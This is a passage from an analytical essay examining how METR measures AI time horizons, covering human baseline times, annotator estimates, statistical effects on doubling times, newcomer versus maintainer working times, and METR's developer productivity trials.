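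Part of the eightfold gap comes from METR's conversion. The 3.9 minutes is the geometric mean of one and 15 minutes, not an estimate the annotators made, so METR seems to have chosen one minute as the lower end of the range. With a lower end of five minutes, the assigned length would have been 8.7 minutes and the gap less than fourfold. The fairest way to judge the annotators is by their own upper limit of 15 minutes, and the baseliners took 2.2 times that long on average.

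Luck is unlikely to explain even this smaller gap. If a typical newcomer needed exactly 15 minutes for each of the four issues, the usual variation between METR's baseliners would produce an average of 33 minutes or more only about 2% of the time. Either the annotators estimated badly, or their estimates were right for someone other than a typical newcomer.

Kwa and colleagues offer both explanations. They call the estimates for the easiest group "likely more inaccurate", which suggests the raters guessed badly. But they also warn that the ratings may be too short for someone without context, and elsewhere say the ratings are meant to represent a high-context maintainer's time. That last description goes too far, because someone who has spent a few hours with a codebase knows much more than a newcomer but much less than a maintainer.

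The pattern of the results favours the explanation that the baseliners were less familiar with the code. If the annotators were right, an engineer who knew the code would take 4 to 15 minutes on each of the four easy issues. The baseliners averaged 46 minutes (arithmetic mean), about 30 to 40 minutes more. Adding the same amount to a two-hour issue gives roughly two and a half hours. The baseliners took a little less than that on the two hard issues, which is well within the annotators' range.

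Multiplying every time by eight would fit much worse, because a two-hour issue would then take an outsider 16 hours. Results from METR's own repository support the same conclusion, since three issues that took maintainers five minutes took outsiders 69, 81 and 93 minutes. Times of 67 and 84 minutes are therefore about what we would expect from newcomers, even if the annotators' estimates were perfect.

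But the evidence is thin, because METR timed only two hard issues and the annotators' range for them was so wide that almost any reasonable guess would have fallen within it. If both issues would take an engineer who knows the codebase just over an hour, then newcomers needed about twice as long, and a multiplier of two would fit all six issues reasonably well. The annotators could also have made a mistake that matters only on short tasks, such as forgetting to count the time it takes to run the tests.

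Two simple experiments could show which explanation is right. METR could give new baseliners a few hours with the codebase before starting the clock. If they then solved the easy issues in less than 15 minutes, the original estimates were accurate for someone who knows the code. Alternatively, METR could ask the annotators how long a newcomer would need. If they answered 30 to 40 minutes for the easy issues, they had understood the work correctly, and METR had applied estimates meant for someone familiar with the codebase to newcomers.

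For a horizon in newcomers' time, the lengths of the easy issues are too short whatever the cause, which makes weaker models look worse than they are and progress look faster than it is. The remedy does depend on the cause, because better annotators would not help if the original ones correctly answered a different question.

### Prices and language models as substitutes

One of the main arguments in METR's defence is that horizons have also risen on other organisations' benchmarks, which suggests that the trend is not specific to METR's tasks. Replying to readers of Transformer, Witkin objected that task annotators "guesstimated" many of the times on those benchmarks. He thinks the benchmarks share too many sources of error to confirm each other.

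This is a fair objection to treating them as independent checks on the exact horizons, but it is weaker against the finding that horizons are rising. Annotators' mistakes do not by themselves produce a rising trend, because models still have to solve issues that earlier models could not. The SWE-bench results show that these mistakes can stretch or compress parts of the scale.

Other evaluators have used prices. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of 1,400 software tasks from the freelance marketplace Upwork, for which clients paid more than $1 million in total, or an average of at least $714 per task. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its contractors, $714 would buy about 7 to 14 hours of work.

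A price has an advantage over a researcher's estimate because someone paid it. But it also reflects how urgently the client needed the work, how well they understood the problem and what other freelancers were charging. A client who offers $1,000 to fix a faulty payment page may care more about lost sales than about how many hours the fix takes.

OpenAI found that the price of a SWE-Lancer task did not correlate with a model's chance of completing it. METR's January note describes price as a reasonable stand-in for engineers' hours and leaves unexplained why it failed to predict success. Prices may be a poor measure of working time, which would be a problem only for this substitute. Or working time may be a poor predictor of AI success on these tasks, which would be a problem for time horizons in general. Measuring working times for even a few dozen of the tasks would help to decide between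 these explanations.

Language models can estimate times far more cheaply than people can. Epoch AI used three of them to estimate how long the changes to OpenAI's Codex repository would take an engineer who already knew the code. Specifying the engineer avoids the confusion in the SWE-bench results about whose time was being estimated, but it is not evidence that the estimates are right.

Using AI to estimate task lengths also weakens the main attraction of METR's scale, which is that the lengths come from people alone. A model might give a task a long estimate because it has trouble seeing how to do it. Its failures would then seem to confirm that long tasks are hard for AI. A newer model that finds the same task easy might give it a shorter estimate, so the scale could shrink as models improve and hide some of their progress. Evaluators can keep the scale from shrinking by having one model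 rate all the tasks and keeping its ratings fixed. To keep a model's own difficulties from inflating its estimates, they need measured human times to check the ratings against.

### How accurate does an estimate have to be?

People can misjudge even their own working time. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed AI had reduced it by 20%, but their time had increased by 19%. Comparing work with and without AI is different from estimating the length of a task, but these developers had just done the work themselves and were still wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

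An estimate of task length that was off by a factor of 1.5 would be quite good. A single successful baseline has only an 80% chance of being within a factor of 2.7 of a task's true length. An expert whose estimates were usually within a factor of two would be more accurate than one timed person and cost far less. METR would lose little by using such an expert on tasks where it could otherwise afford only one baseline.

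The greater danger is that estimates can all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose METR had one baseline for each of Cotra's 19 long tasks. Some of the measured times would be too long and others too short, so the typical error in their average would be only about 20%. Now suppose one team estimated all 19 lengths and tended to guess half the true time. The average would be too low by about a factor of two, and adding more tasks would not reduce that error.

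METR can look for such a tendency by asking its estimators to rate tasks that have already been timed, without showing them the results. The SWE-bench comparison was a small version of this test. If each task had one baseline and the estimators were always wrong by the same factor, about 15 tasks would be enough to detect a 1.5-fold error. It would take more tasks if their errors varied, but Time Horizon 1.1 has about 160 with measured times.

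Most of those tasks are short, however. The SWE-bench annotators' ratings seemed far too low for newcomers on the easy issues but about right on the hard ones, so a correction that works for 20-minute tasks could make the estimates for 20-hour tasks worse. To check estimates for the longest tasks, METR would have to pay people to work on some of them until they finished, well beyond eight hours. Timing a handful of these tasks would be enough to reveal a large error.

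## How far do these choices move horizons and trends?

A uniform error in the human times changes every horizon but not the doubling time. An uneven error changes the doubling time as well.

Horizons and their doubling time have both changed quickly. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had put the chance of a horizon above 40 hours by the end of the year at only one in five.

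### The same factor for every task

METR's formula, p = σ(β(log h − log t)), depends on task length t only through the difference between log h and log t. Multiplying every length by c adds log c to every log t. The AI's successes and failures stay the same, so the best fit also adds log c to log h. The horizon h is therefore multiplied by c, and the slope β does not change.

Every other AI's horizon changes by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same.

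The choice of whose working time to use does change the date at which AI reaches a fixed threshold, such as a horizon of one month. If maintainers are k times faster than METR's baseliners, a task that takes a maintainer a month would take a baseliner k months. AI would therefore need log₂ k more doublings to reach a one-month horizon in maintainer time than in baseliner time. METR found a 5- to 18-fold gap on its own code, which corresponds to 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings.

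The next table converts this and three smaller changes into calendar time. The figures for the spread between people and for failed attempts come from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, and the figure for arithmetic means comes from METR's January 2026 note.

| Change in the human times | Effect on horizons | Doublings | Threshold moves, at 207 days per doubling | Threshold moves, at 3.6 months per doubling |
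|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers instead of contractors | 5 to 18 times shorter | 2.3 to 4.2 | 1.3 to 2.4 years later | 8 to 15 months later |
| Everyone faster or slower by the typical spread between people | 2.3 times shorter or longer | 1.2 | 8 months later or earlier | 4 months later or earlier |
| Failed attempts counted | 28–47% longer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 to 4 months earlier | 1 to 2 months earlier |
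| Arithmetic instead of geometric means | 25% longer | 0.3 | 2 months earlier | 1 month earlier |

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the 207-day doubling trend and found that it would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in about mid-2029. Measured in maintainers' time, the same trend would reach one month between late 2030 and late 2031. If the trend is faster, the choice of people shifts these dates less, because each extra doubling takes less time. The trend's speed doesn't change how much the choice affects the horizon on a given day. A 40-hour horizon in contractors' time would be between 2.2 and 8 hours in maintainers' time.

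These estimates assume one ratio for every task, which is doubtful when comparing outsiders with maintainers. METR's four pairs of times fit a fixed difference of about 80 minutes at least as well as a fixed multiple. If outsiders always take 80 minutes longer, a task that takes a maintainer 167 hours takes an outsider a little over 168, and the date of a one-month horizon moves by about two days instead of up to 2.4 years. METR's test tasks also need less context than real issues, so even if their ratio is constant, it is probably below the range of 5 to 18.

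### A factor that depends on task length

Suppose instead that a second group of people would need t′ = a × t^b for a task that takes the first group t. The exponent b describes how the ratio between the two groups' times changes with task length. When b = 1, the second group takes a times as long on every task, as in the first case. When b is greater than 1, the second group's times are more spread out because they are shorter than the first group's on short tasks, longer on long tasks, or both.

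Taking logarithms gives log t′ = log a + b log t. Solving for log t and putting the result into METR's formula gives

p = σ((β/b)(log(a × h^b) − log t′))

This has the same form as the original, with a horizon of a × h^b and a slope of β/b. If h doubles, the new horizon rises by a factor of 2^b, or b doublings, so the doubling time is divided by b.

For example, if a slower group's time only doubles when the baseliners' time quadruples, then b = ½, and a doubling time of six months becomes a year.

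The six SWE-bench Verified issues that METR timed give an estimate of b. The easy ones, with an assigned length of 3.9 minutes, took baseliners 32.9 minutes on average, and the hard ones, with an assigned length of 120 minutes, took 131.6. A fourfold increase in baseliners' time corresponds to a 31-fold increase on the annotators' scale, so b = log 31 / log 4, or about 2.5.

On METR's own tasks, the horizons of 2024 models doubled every 143 days. Dividing that by b gives a predicted doubling time of about 58 days on the annotators' scale. Kwa and colleagues found about 70 days when they calculated horizons from the SWE-bench ratings, and they suggested this kind of distortion as a reason for the faster doubling.

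The calculation is only an illustration, because it rests on six timed tasks. The usual spread between baseliners could by itself put b anywhere from about 1.7 to 4.8 (one standard error either way), giving a doubling time between 30 and 86 days. The result also depends on how METR converted the ratings. If the range "under 15 minutes" had started at five minutes instead of one, b would be 1.9 and the predicted doubling time would be 75 days. The calculation also assumes that AI improved equally fast on both sets of tasks.

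Even so, it makes the SWE-bench result weaker evidence. In its original announcement, METR presented the result as a check on the trend, using a separate dataset with separately collected human times, and noted that the doubling time there was even shorter. The check supports exponential growth, since a power law turns one exponential into another, but it gives no good reason to think that progress was twice as fast on real issues, because the annotators' times could explain the whole difference.

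Comparing the slopes of the success curves would also test this explanation. Dividing β by b makes the curve flatter, so the 80% horizon should be much further below the 50% horizon on the annotators' scale. A fivefold gap in baseliners' time would be about 50-fold in annotators' time. If the SWE-bench curves are not much flatter than those on METR's tasks, something other than the human times probably explains the faster doubling.

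A fixed onboarding time would distort the trend differently. It has a large effect on short tasks and almost none on long ones, so no single b describes it. Suppose outsiders always need 80 minutes more than maintainers. If an AI's horizon grows from 85 to 320 minutes in outsiders' time, it grows from 5 to 240 minutes in maintainers' time. That is 5.6 doublings instead of 1.9, so growth would look about three times as fast in maintainers' time. Once horizons reached a few days, the two trends would be almost identical.

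We can use the same formula to estimate the effect of Witkin's objection that expertise saves more time on long tasks. Suppose experts are no faster than METR's baseliners on two-second tasks (GPT-2's horizon), and their advantage grows steadily to 18-fold on 110-minute tasks (o3's horizon). Then b is 0.64, and the trend is still exponential, but its doubling time rises from 207 days to about 320.

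### Why random errors shorten the 80% horizon

Baseliners and estimators also make errors that differ from task to task. METR's March 2026 analysis compared measured times with estimates made before the tasks were timed. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, while about the same share of single timed attempts were within a factor of three.

Errors like these make an AI look less consistent than it is. An AI that always succeeds on tasks with a true length under an hour and always fails on longer ones would have 50% and 80% horizons of 60 minutes. If METR had one baseline per task, the AI would fail some tasks recorded as 30 minutes because they really take over an hour, and complete some recorded as two hours because they really take less than one.

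With METR's usual spread, and true task lengths distributed evenly on a logarithmic scale, the AI would seem to succeed on 81% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 19% of two-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon would still be 60 minutes, but its 80% horizon would drop to 31 minutes. The 80% horizon would be 41 minutes with three successful baselines per task, and 25 minutes with expert estimates alone.

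The errors reduce β in the formula. METR calculates the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a smaller β shortens that horizon even when h stays the same.

For the best models, a flatter curve can also lengthen the 50% horizon. METR's suite had no tasks over 30 hours, so these models had few failures on long tasks to show where the curve should fall below 50%. That point depended heavily on the slope, which depended partly on how the model did on much shorter tasks.

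METR demonstrated this by changing the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although these results were better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for failures on easy tasks. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

Because the true task lengths are unknown, METR used a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation) to estimate what the horizons would be without errors in the lengths. At each level of added error, it randomly altered the lengths 200 times and recalculated the horizons. It assumed larger errors for estimated times than for measured ones, and smaller errors where more people had succeeded. It then fitted a trend to the results across the error levels and extended that trend back to zero error.

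For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. Before Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, errors in task lengths made little difference to 50% horizons.

These corrections are very uncertain. When METR added about as much error to the data as it thought they already contained, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 rose by between 0% and 150%. METR judged overall that a correction would reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out reductions of 0% or 60%. It thought 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, and could not rule out 50% longer.

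The choice of curve also matters. When METR gave all the models the same slope, correcting for errors reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by only 6%, because a model's own results could no longer flatten its curve. The shared-slope method gave a lower horizon than the usual method before the correction, and its corrected horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes was close to the usual method's corrected result. It also predicted results on unseen task families better than any other curve METR tried.

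### METR's case for the slope

METR has always had more confidence in the trend than in any particular horizon. In December 2025 it reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's note on limitations, the author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and considered the long-run doubling time and the date when the trend would reach a horizon of one month more important.

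Kwa and colleagues give a statistical reason for this. All the models attempt the same tasks, and tasks that take people equally long vary a lot in difficulty for AI. If METR happened to choose two-hour tasks that are easy for AI, every model near that level gets a longer horizon. Such errors move the models' horizons up or down together, so they affect the slope of the trend less than they affect each model's horizon.

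In a sensitivity analysis, Kwa and colleagues tested how far other errors could move the date of a one-month horizon. They made 10,000 random changes to their data for each source of error, resampling the tasks, the AI's runs and the models in separate tests. They also tried ten combinations of settings for the curve, with and without giving less weight to large task families.

Random errors in the human times, as large as the spread between baseliners, had very little effect. For the whole analysis, the 80% interval for the date ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. That interval excludes future changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues consider the largest sources of uncertainty.

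METR argues that errors that grow with task length matter little because its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. By the second derivation, if the error grows by a factor of k as task length grows by a factor of R, b differs from 1 by log k / log R. An error that grew to twofold over METR's whole range would change b by only 0.075, and the doubling time by about 8%.

An error that grew to 18-fold would change b by 0.31, which is large enough to matter. METR's argument works well for modest errors but less well for the largest gap in its own data.

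ErnestScribbler tested the human times more thoroughly in November 2026. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty from having few or no successful attempts through to the horizons and the doubling time. Some other versions accounted for failed attempts, which METR drops because people often fail for reasons that don't apply to AI. Others shifted the human times by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's.

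No version changed the doubling time by 10% or more. If that holds for the latest trend, its doubling time of 3.6 months could be anywhere from about 3.2 to 4 months. Horizons changed much more. Shifting the human times by the typical spread moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Counting failures lengthens horizons by 28–47% but barely affects the long-run trend, because even if the newest model gained the full 47% and GPT-2 gained nothing, that would add just over half a doubling to the nearly twelve between GPT-2 and o3, or about 5%. The reanalysis does not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could cause a larger error. If it did, b would be less than 1, and AI would be improving faster than the recorded trend suggests.

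### Equal ratios are not equal steps for AI

The two derivations assume, as METR's curve does, that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time a task's length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a curve that could bend but never fall, and used the same curve for every AI. In a second model, they also gave each task its own difficulty, inferred from how the AI systems did on it.

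The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. To check that the curve was more than a better fit to the same data, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their models predicted the results better than METR's best straight-line version on all 12 measures.

The correction matters most for AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and it moves some of those horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. An AI with a horizon of 15 minutes is almost two doublings ahead of one with a horizon of 4 minutes, or about 13 months of progress at the long-run rate. But in the new model, the two have similar chances of success at every task length. Most of the apparent progress comes from a part of the scale where human time has little to do with difficulty.

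Random error in the human times could be part of the reason. On short tasks, baseliners spent a large but varying share of their time reading instructions, so two tasks with the same recorded length can involve very different amounts of work. Nguyen and Fithian take the human times as given, so their analysis can't distinguish this error from a real plateau in difficulty.

They also calculated each AI's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's trend may therefore track general ability on its tasks better than it tracks the human time those tasks take. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

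The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes the objection further. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a big leap, require a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. The essay argues that no measure of AI capability provides such a scale. The power-law case supports part of this argument, because two groups of people can supply equally honest times that produce doubling times differing by a factor of b. A less regular difference between the groups could even turn an exponential trend into another shape.

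A doubling time can be useful even if it doesn't measure capability in general. It is clear what it means to say that AI can now complete tasks that take a specified group of people twice as long as the tasks it could complete 3.6 months ago. But it doesn't follow that every doubling is an equal advance in ability, or that another group's times would give the same rate.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep sections, and that checks based on a straight line would not reveal them. The warning applies to the tasks METR added in November 2026, especially those whose lengths are estimates.

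### Did progress really speed up in 2025?

The evidence for a stable slope comes mostly from the whole period since 2019. The recent acceleration depends on a much narrower range of task lengths, so the same errors affect it more.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. According to METR's January 2026 note, horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, which is 2.6 doublings, or one every three and a half months.

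This is where Tom Cunningham's objection, that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, matters most. Here is how a twofold error in their estimated lengths would change the sixfold growth, assuming that it affects the tasks near the end of the period but not those near the beginning:

| Recorded lengths of the longer tasks | True growth in nine months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6-fold | 3.5 months |
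| Twice the true length | 3-fold | 5.7 months |
| Half the true length | 12-fold | 2.5 months |

The long-run doubling time was 6.8 months, so overestimating the length of the longer tasks by a factor of two would account for most of the apparent acceleration, and a factor of 2.4 would account for all of it. Over METR's full range, the twofold error would barely matter.

An error of this size is quite possible in either direction. Leaving out failed attempts makes long tasks look too short, while random errors make some of the longest look too long.

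METR checked for overestimates by treating every task rated above eight hours as an eight-hour task. This reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks were not the cause of the high figures. The check would miss a task recorded as six hours long that really takes two, an error of the kind that matters most for models with horizons of about five hours.

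Some independent evidence comes from AECI, a measure that Anthropic bases on benchmark scores. METR estimated that progress on AECI had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The fall in the doubling time of horizons from 207 days to 3.6 months is also a 1.9-fold acceleration. The exact match is a coincidence, because the two estimates compare different periods and use different units. But since progress accelerated on both scales, misjudged human times are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

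This makes Cunningham's objection less worrying for 2026 than for most of 2025, which came before the acceleration on Anthropic's measure. A modest acceleration in that earlier period, like the one Greenblatt describes, could still come largely from errors in the lengths of a few dozen tasks.

It is harder to know whether the acceleration will continue. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of Time Horizon 1.1, fitted four differently shaped trends to the results. All four fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. If the 3.6-month doubling time held, a 40-hour horizon would grow to one month in about two doublings, or seven months. If the 5- to 18-fold gap applied, reaching a one-month horizon in maintainers' time would take between 16 and 22 months, so the forecast would rely on the trend keeping its shape for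 two to three times as long.

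## What do these times allow us to say about AI and human workers?

An AI with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do two hours of an employee's normal work, because the horizon is based on how long tasks take a capable newcomer, while the employee already knows the project.

For example, issue 11 in METR's internal experiment took a contractor about 90 minutes and a maintainer 5. If an AI completes 16 tasks like this one, it does work that would take contractors about 24 hours, or three working days. But if the company would otherwise have given the tasks to the maintainer, the AI saves at most 80 minutes, and a manager who expects it to save three days of the maintainer's time is wrong by a factor of 18.

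### From tasks to jobs

METR gives three reasons why an AI with an eight-hour horizon could not automate all jobs. One is context, and another is that METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a follow-up on other kinds of work, METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models processed images poorly. At that ratio, an AI with a two-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on screen work.

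The third reason is that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of "messy" work, such as irreversible mistakes and surroundings that change during the work. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature lowered the AI's success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for task length. However, success rates rose over time about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

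More realistic tasks do not fully solve the problem. OpenAI built its GDPval benchmark with hundreds of experts, who supplied work from a wide range of jobs. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. One possible reason is that a realistic task can still be a small part of a job. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25–35% of software development work. If AI halved the time spent writing code and changed nothing else, developing software would take only 12.5–17.5% less time.

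Reliability matters too. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are damaging or hard to spot. As an illustration, if METR's curve held at such high success rates and the 80% horizon were a fifth of the 50% horizon, an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 98% reliable only on tasks of up to about 26 minutes. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

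Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work that AI can take over. The AI may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated, so each one takes a person longer to fix. At very long horizons, it is also unclear what the AI is replacing. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or with no feedback at all. METR's tasks can't distinguish these cases because they include no conversation with a person.

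### The case for newcomers and the case for insiders

Newcomers' time is a suitable measure for self-contained tasks. If a company needs a new script to convert data between two formats, the script has no maintainer yet, so the alternative to AI is a freelancer or an employee who has never seen the problem. METR's times reflect fairly well how long such people take.

Newcomers' time is also the only kind that evaluators can measure for most test tasks. Evaluators can find newcomers for any task, but METR wrote many of its tasks for the test, so the only insiders are the people who designed those tasks, and they already know the answers.

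Like a newcomer, an AI usually starts a task without knowing the project's history. METR's internal experiment gives some support to using newcomers' times to predict whether an AI will succeed.

The argument for using insiders' time is that employers compare AI with the staff they have. A company with a bug to fix usually employs someone who knows the code, so the 90 minutes a contractor would need matter only if the company would otherwise hire one.

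The onboarding argument, that an insider's time leaves out the cost of learning the project, is weaker here. The company has already paid for that learning and can't get the money back by giving the next task to an AI. The cost does matter when the company decides whether to hire and train another person. The company could therefore reasonably use insiders' time to assign this week's work and add the cost of onboarding when planning next year's hiring.

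Many workers fall between the two groups. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a forecast from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes tasks that would take a skilled research engineer inside the company a full day if the engineer didn't have much context on the particular task. Such an engineer knows the company's tools and goals but may never have opened the relevant files, and would probably need less time than a contractor and more than the code's maintainer.

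Reporting both times would show how much time context saves. Suppose two tasks each take a contractor 90 minutes, but a maintainer needs 5 minutes for one and 80 for the other. METR's formula predicts the same chance of success for an AI on both. But an AI would save an employer with a maintainer at most 5 minutes of work on the first and 80 on the second. The times also show where better documentation might help, since a contractor spends up to 85 minutes on the first task making up for things the maintainer knows, and at most 10 on the second.

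This works only if the contractor and the maintainer are equally skilled and know the same general tools, which wasn't always true in METR's experiment. Evaluators would also have to pay two groups of people, and could time both groups only on tasks from real projects. Even a few dozen such tasks would be useful, because METR has both maintainers' and contractors' times for only four.

### When delegating a five-minute task loses time

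An AI that can do a task doesn't necessarily save anyone time, because someone has to describe the task, wait for the result and check it. Kwa and colleagues timed the checking in their experiment to find the net cost of using a model on a real issue. In their view, an AI is competitive only if it costs less in total than having the maintainer do the work.

Suppose a maintainer would need M minutes to do a task. With AI, the maintainer spends q minutes writing the prompt, w minutes waiting and r minutes reviewing the result. The AI's solution is good enough with probability p, and if it isn't, the maintainer does the task by hand. The average time with AI is

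q + w + r + (1 − p)M

This is less than M only if q + w + r < pM. The same condition applies if the maintainer has the AI retry after each failure, as long as every attempt takes the same time and has the same chance of success.

Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review a submission. For a five-minute task, even an AI that never fails therefore saves time only if prompting and waiting take less than 1.5 minutes. If the AI succeeds 70% of the time, it saves an average of 3.5 minutes of work per task (0.7 × 5), and the review takes just as long.

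For the next table, we assume that the AI succeeds half the time, prompting takes two minutes, and the person does other work instead of waiting. Contractors needed eight minutes for a review.

| Who would otherwise do the task | Time without AI | Average time with AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 3 minutes lost |
| Maintainer, on a longer task | 20 minutes | 15.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes saved |
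| Contractor | 90 minutes | 55 minutes | 35 minutes saved |

The first and last rows could describe the same task and the same AI. An AI with a 90-minute horizon would save the contractor more than half an hour but add three minutes to the maintainer's work. Under these assumptions, a maintainer breaks even at 11 minutes. The contractor's saving is somewhat overstated, since contractors' reviews were much less consistent and the company might want a maintainer to check the result as well.

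The calculation can also underestimate AI. Reviewing was generally much quicker for easy issues, so 3.5 minutes is probably too long for a five-minute task. On Issue 1, the missing folder, OpenAI's o1 averaged a grade of 0.875 over six attempts, which is possible only if at least five were fit to merge. A 3.5-minute review would have left a maintainer 40 to 90 seconds to prompt the model and wait. A one-minute review would have left three to four minutes, and the prompt could have been the error message already in the issue. If a colleague would have reviewed the maintainer's own code anyway, part of the review time isn't extra.

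The cost comparison also depends on whose time is counted. Kwa and colleagues valued human work at $143.61 an hour, based on an average salary for engineers at Google. More than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. At that hourly rate, 90 minutes of a contractor's time costs $215, and five minutes of the maintainer's time costs $12. An AI run that costs a tenth as much as the contractor, about $21.50, therefore costs nearly twice as much as the maintainer, even before the cost of reviewing its work.

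That example is close to the worst case. In *Timelines Forecast*, which predicts when AI will surpass the best human programmers, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated from METR's data that the AI was about 30 times cheaper than a person on a typical task. At that ratio, a run in the example would cost about $7. AI models of a given ability have become much cheaper since, so the reviewer's time is likely to matter more than the price of the run.

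Horizons alone can't show how much time AI saves, because they don't measure q, w or r. METR says that converting a horizon into a speed-up would require data on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves when they use AI on tasks of different lengths. Researchers could get this data from screen recordings or programming tool logs.

### The trial with experienced developers

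METR's 2025 trial measured all of these together by comparing how long experienced developers took with and without AI. The 16 developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a popular code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

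For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers' forecasts implied about 46 minutes with it, but the 19% slowdown that METR measured implies 71 minutes.

This result is compatible with the time horizons of AI models at that point. Lifland and Jurkovic give Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, measured by how long tasks take METR's contractors. The developers were working on tasks that took insiders an hour or two and would probably have taken contractors longer. The AI was therefore likely to fail often, and the developers still had to read its code to find out whether it had.

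The trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested AI tools from the first half of 2025. Its most lasting finding may be that developers misjudged how AI affected their own work. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them could be inaccurate for the same reason.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR published the results in February 2026:

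| Group | Estimated effect of AI on working time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Work that took the returning developers an hour without AI took them about 49 minutes with it. But the intervals for both groups in the second trial include the possibility that AI had no effect.

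The data are unreliable mainly because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

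A few such tasks can make a large difference. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand. AI saves 5% on nine of them and cuts the tenth to two hours, for a total saving of 13.5%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task they had submitted if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the times didn't always measure the same amount of work.

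METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speed-up, though it also judges that the missing developers and tasks are a minority, which limits the error. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum post, estimates a speed-up of about 20% after filling in the missing data with assumptions that deliberately favour high speed-ups, which suggests the correction may be modest. However, that estimate relies on the effects seen in the tasks people submitted, and the tasks they held back could be quite different.

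One alternative METR is considering is to give everyone a fixed task, so that nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI best. This would remove much of the bias, but it would change whose time the experiment measures. Developers who choose work from their own projects already know those projects well, whereas most people given a standard task would be new to it. A large speed-up for newcomers would not show that AI helps maintainers as much.

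### How forecasters convert contractor hours

Forecasters who use METR's trend to predict when AI will replace programmers at AI companies have to decide how long a horizon would be enough. Those programmers know their code well, so forecasters should allow for the difference between them and METR's contractors.

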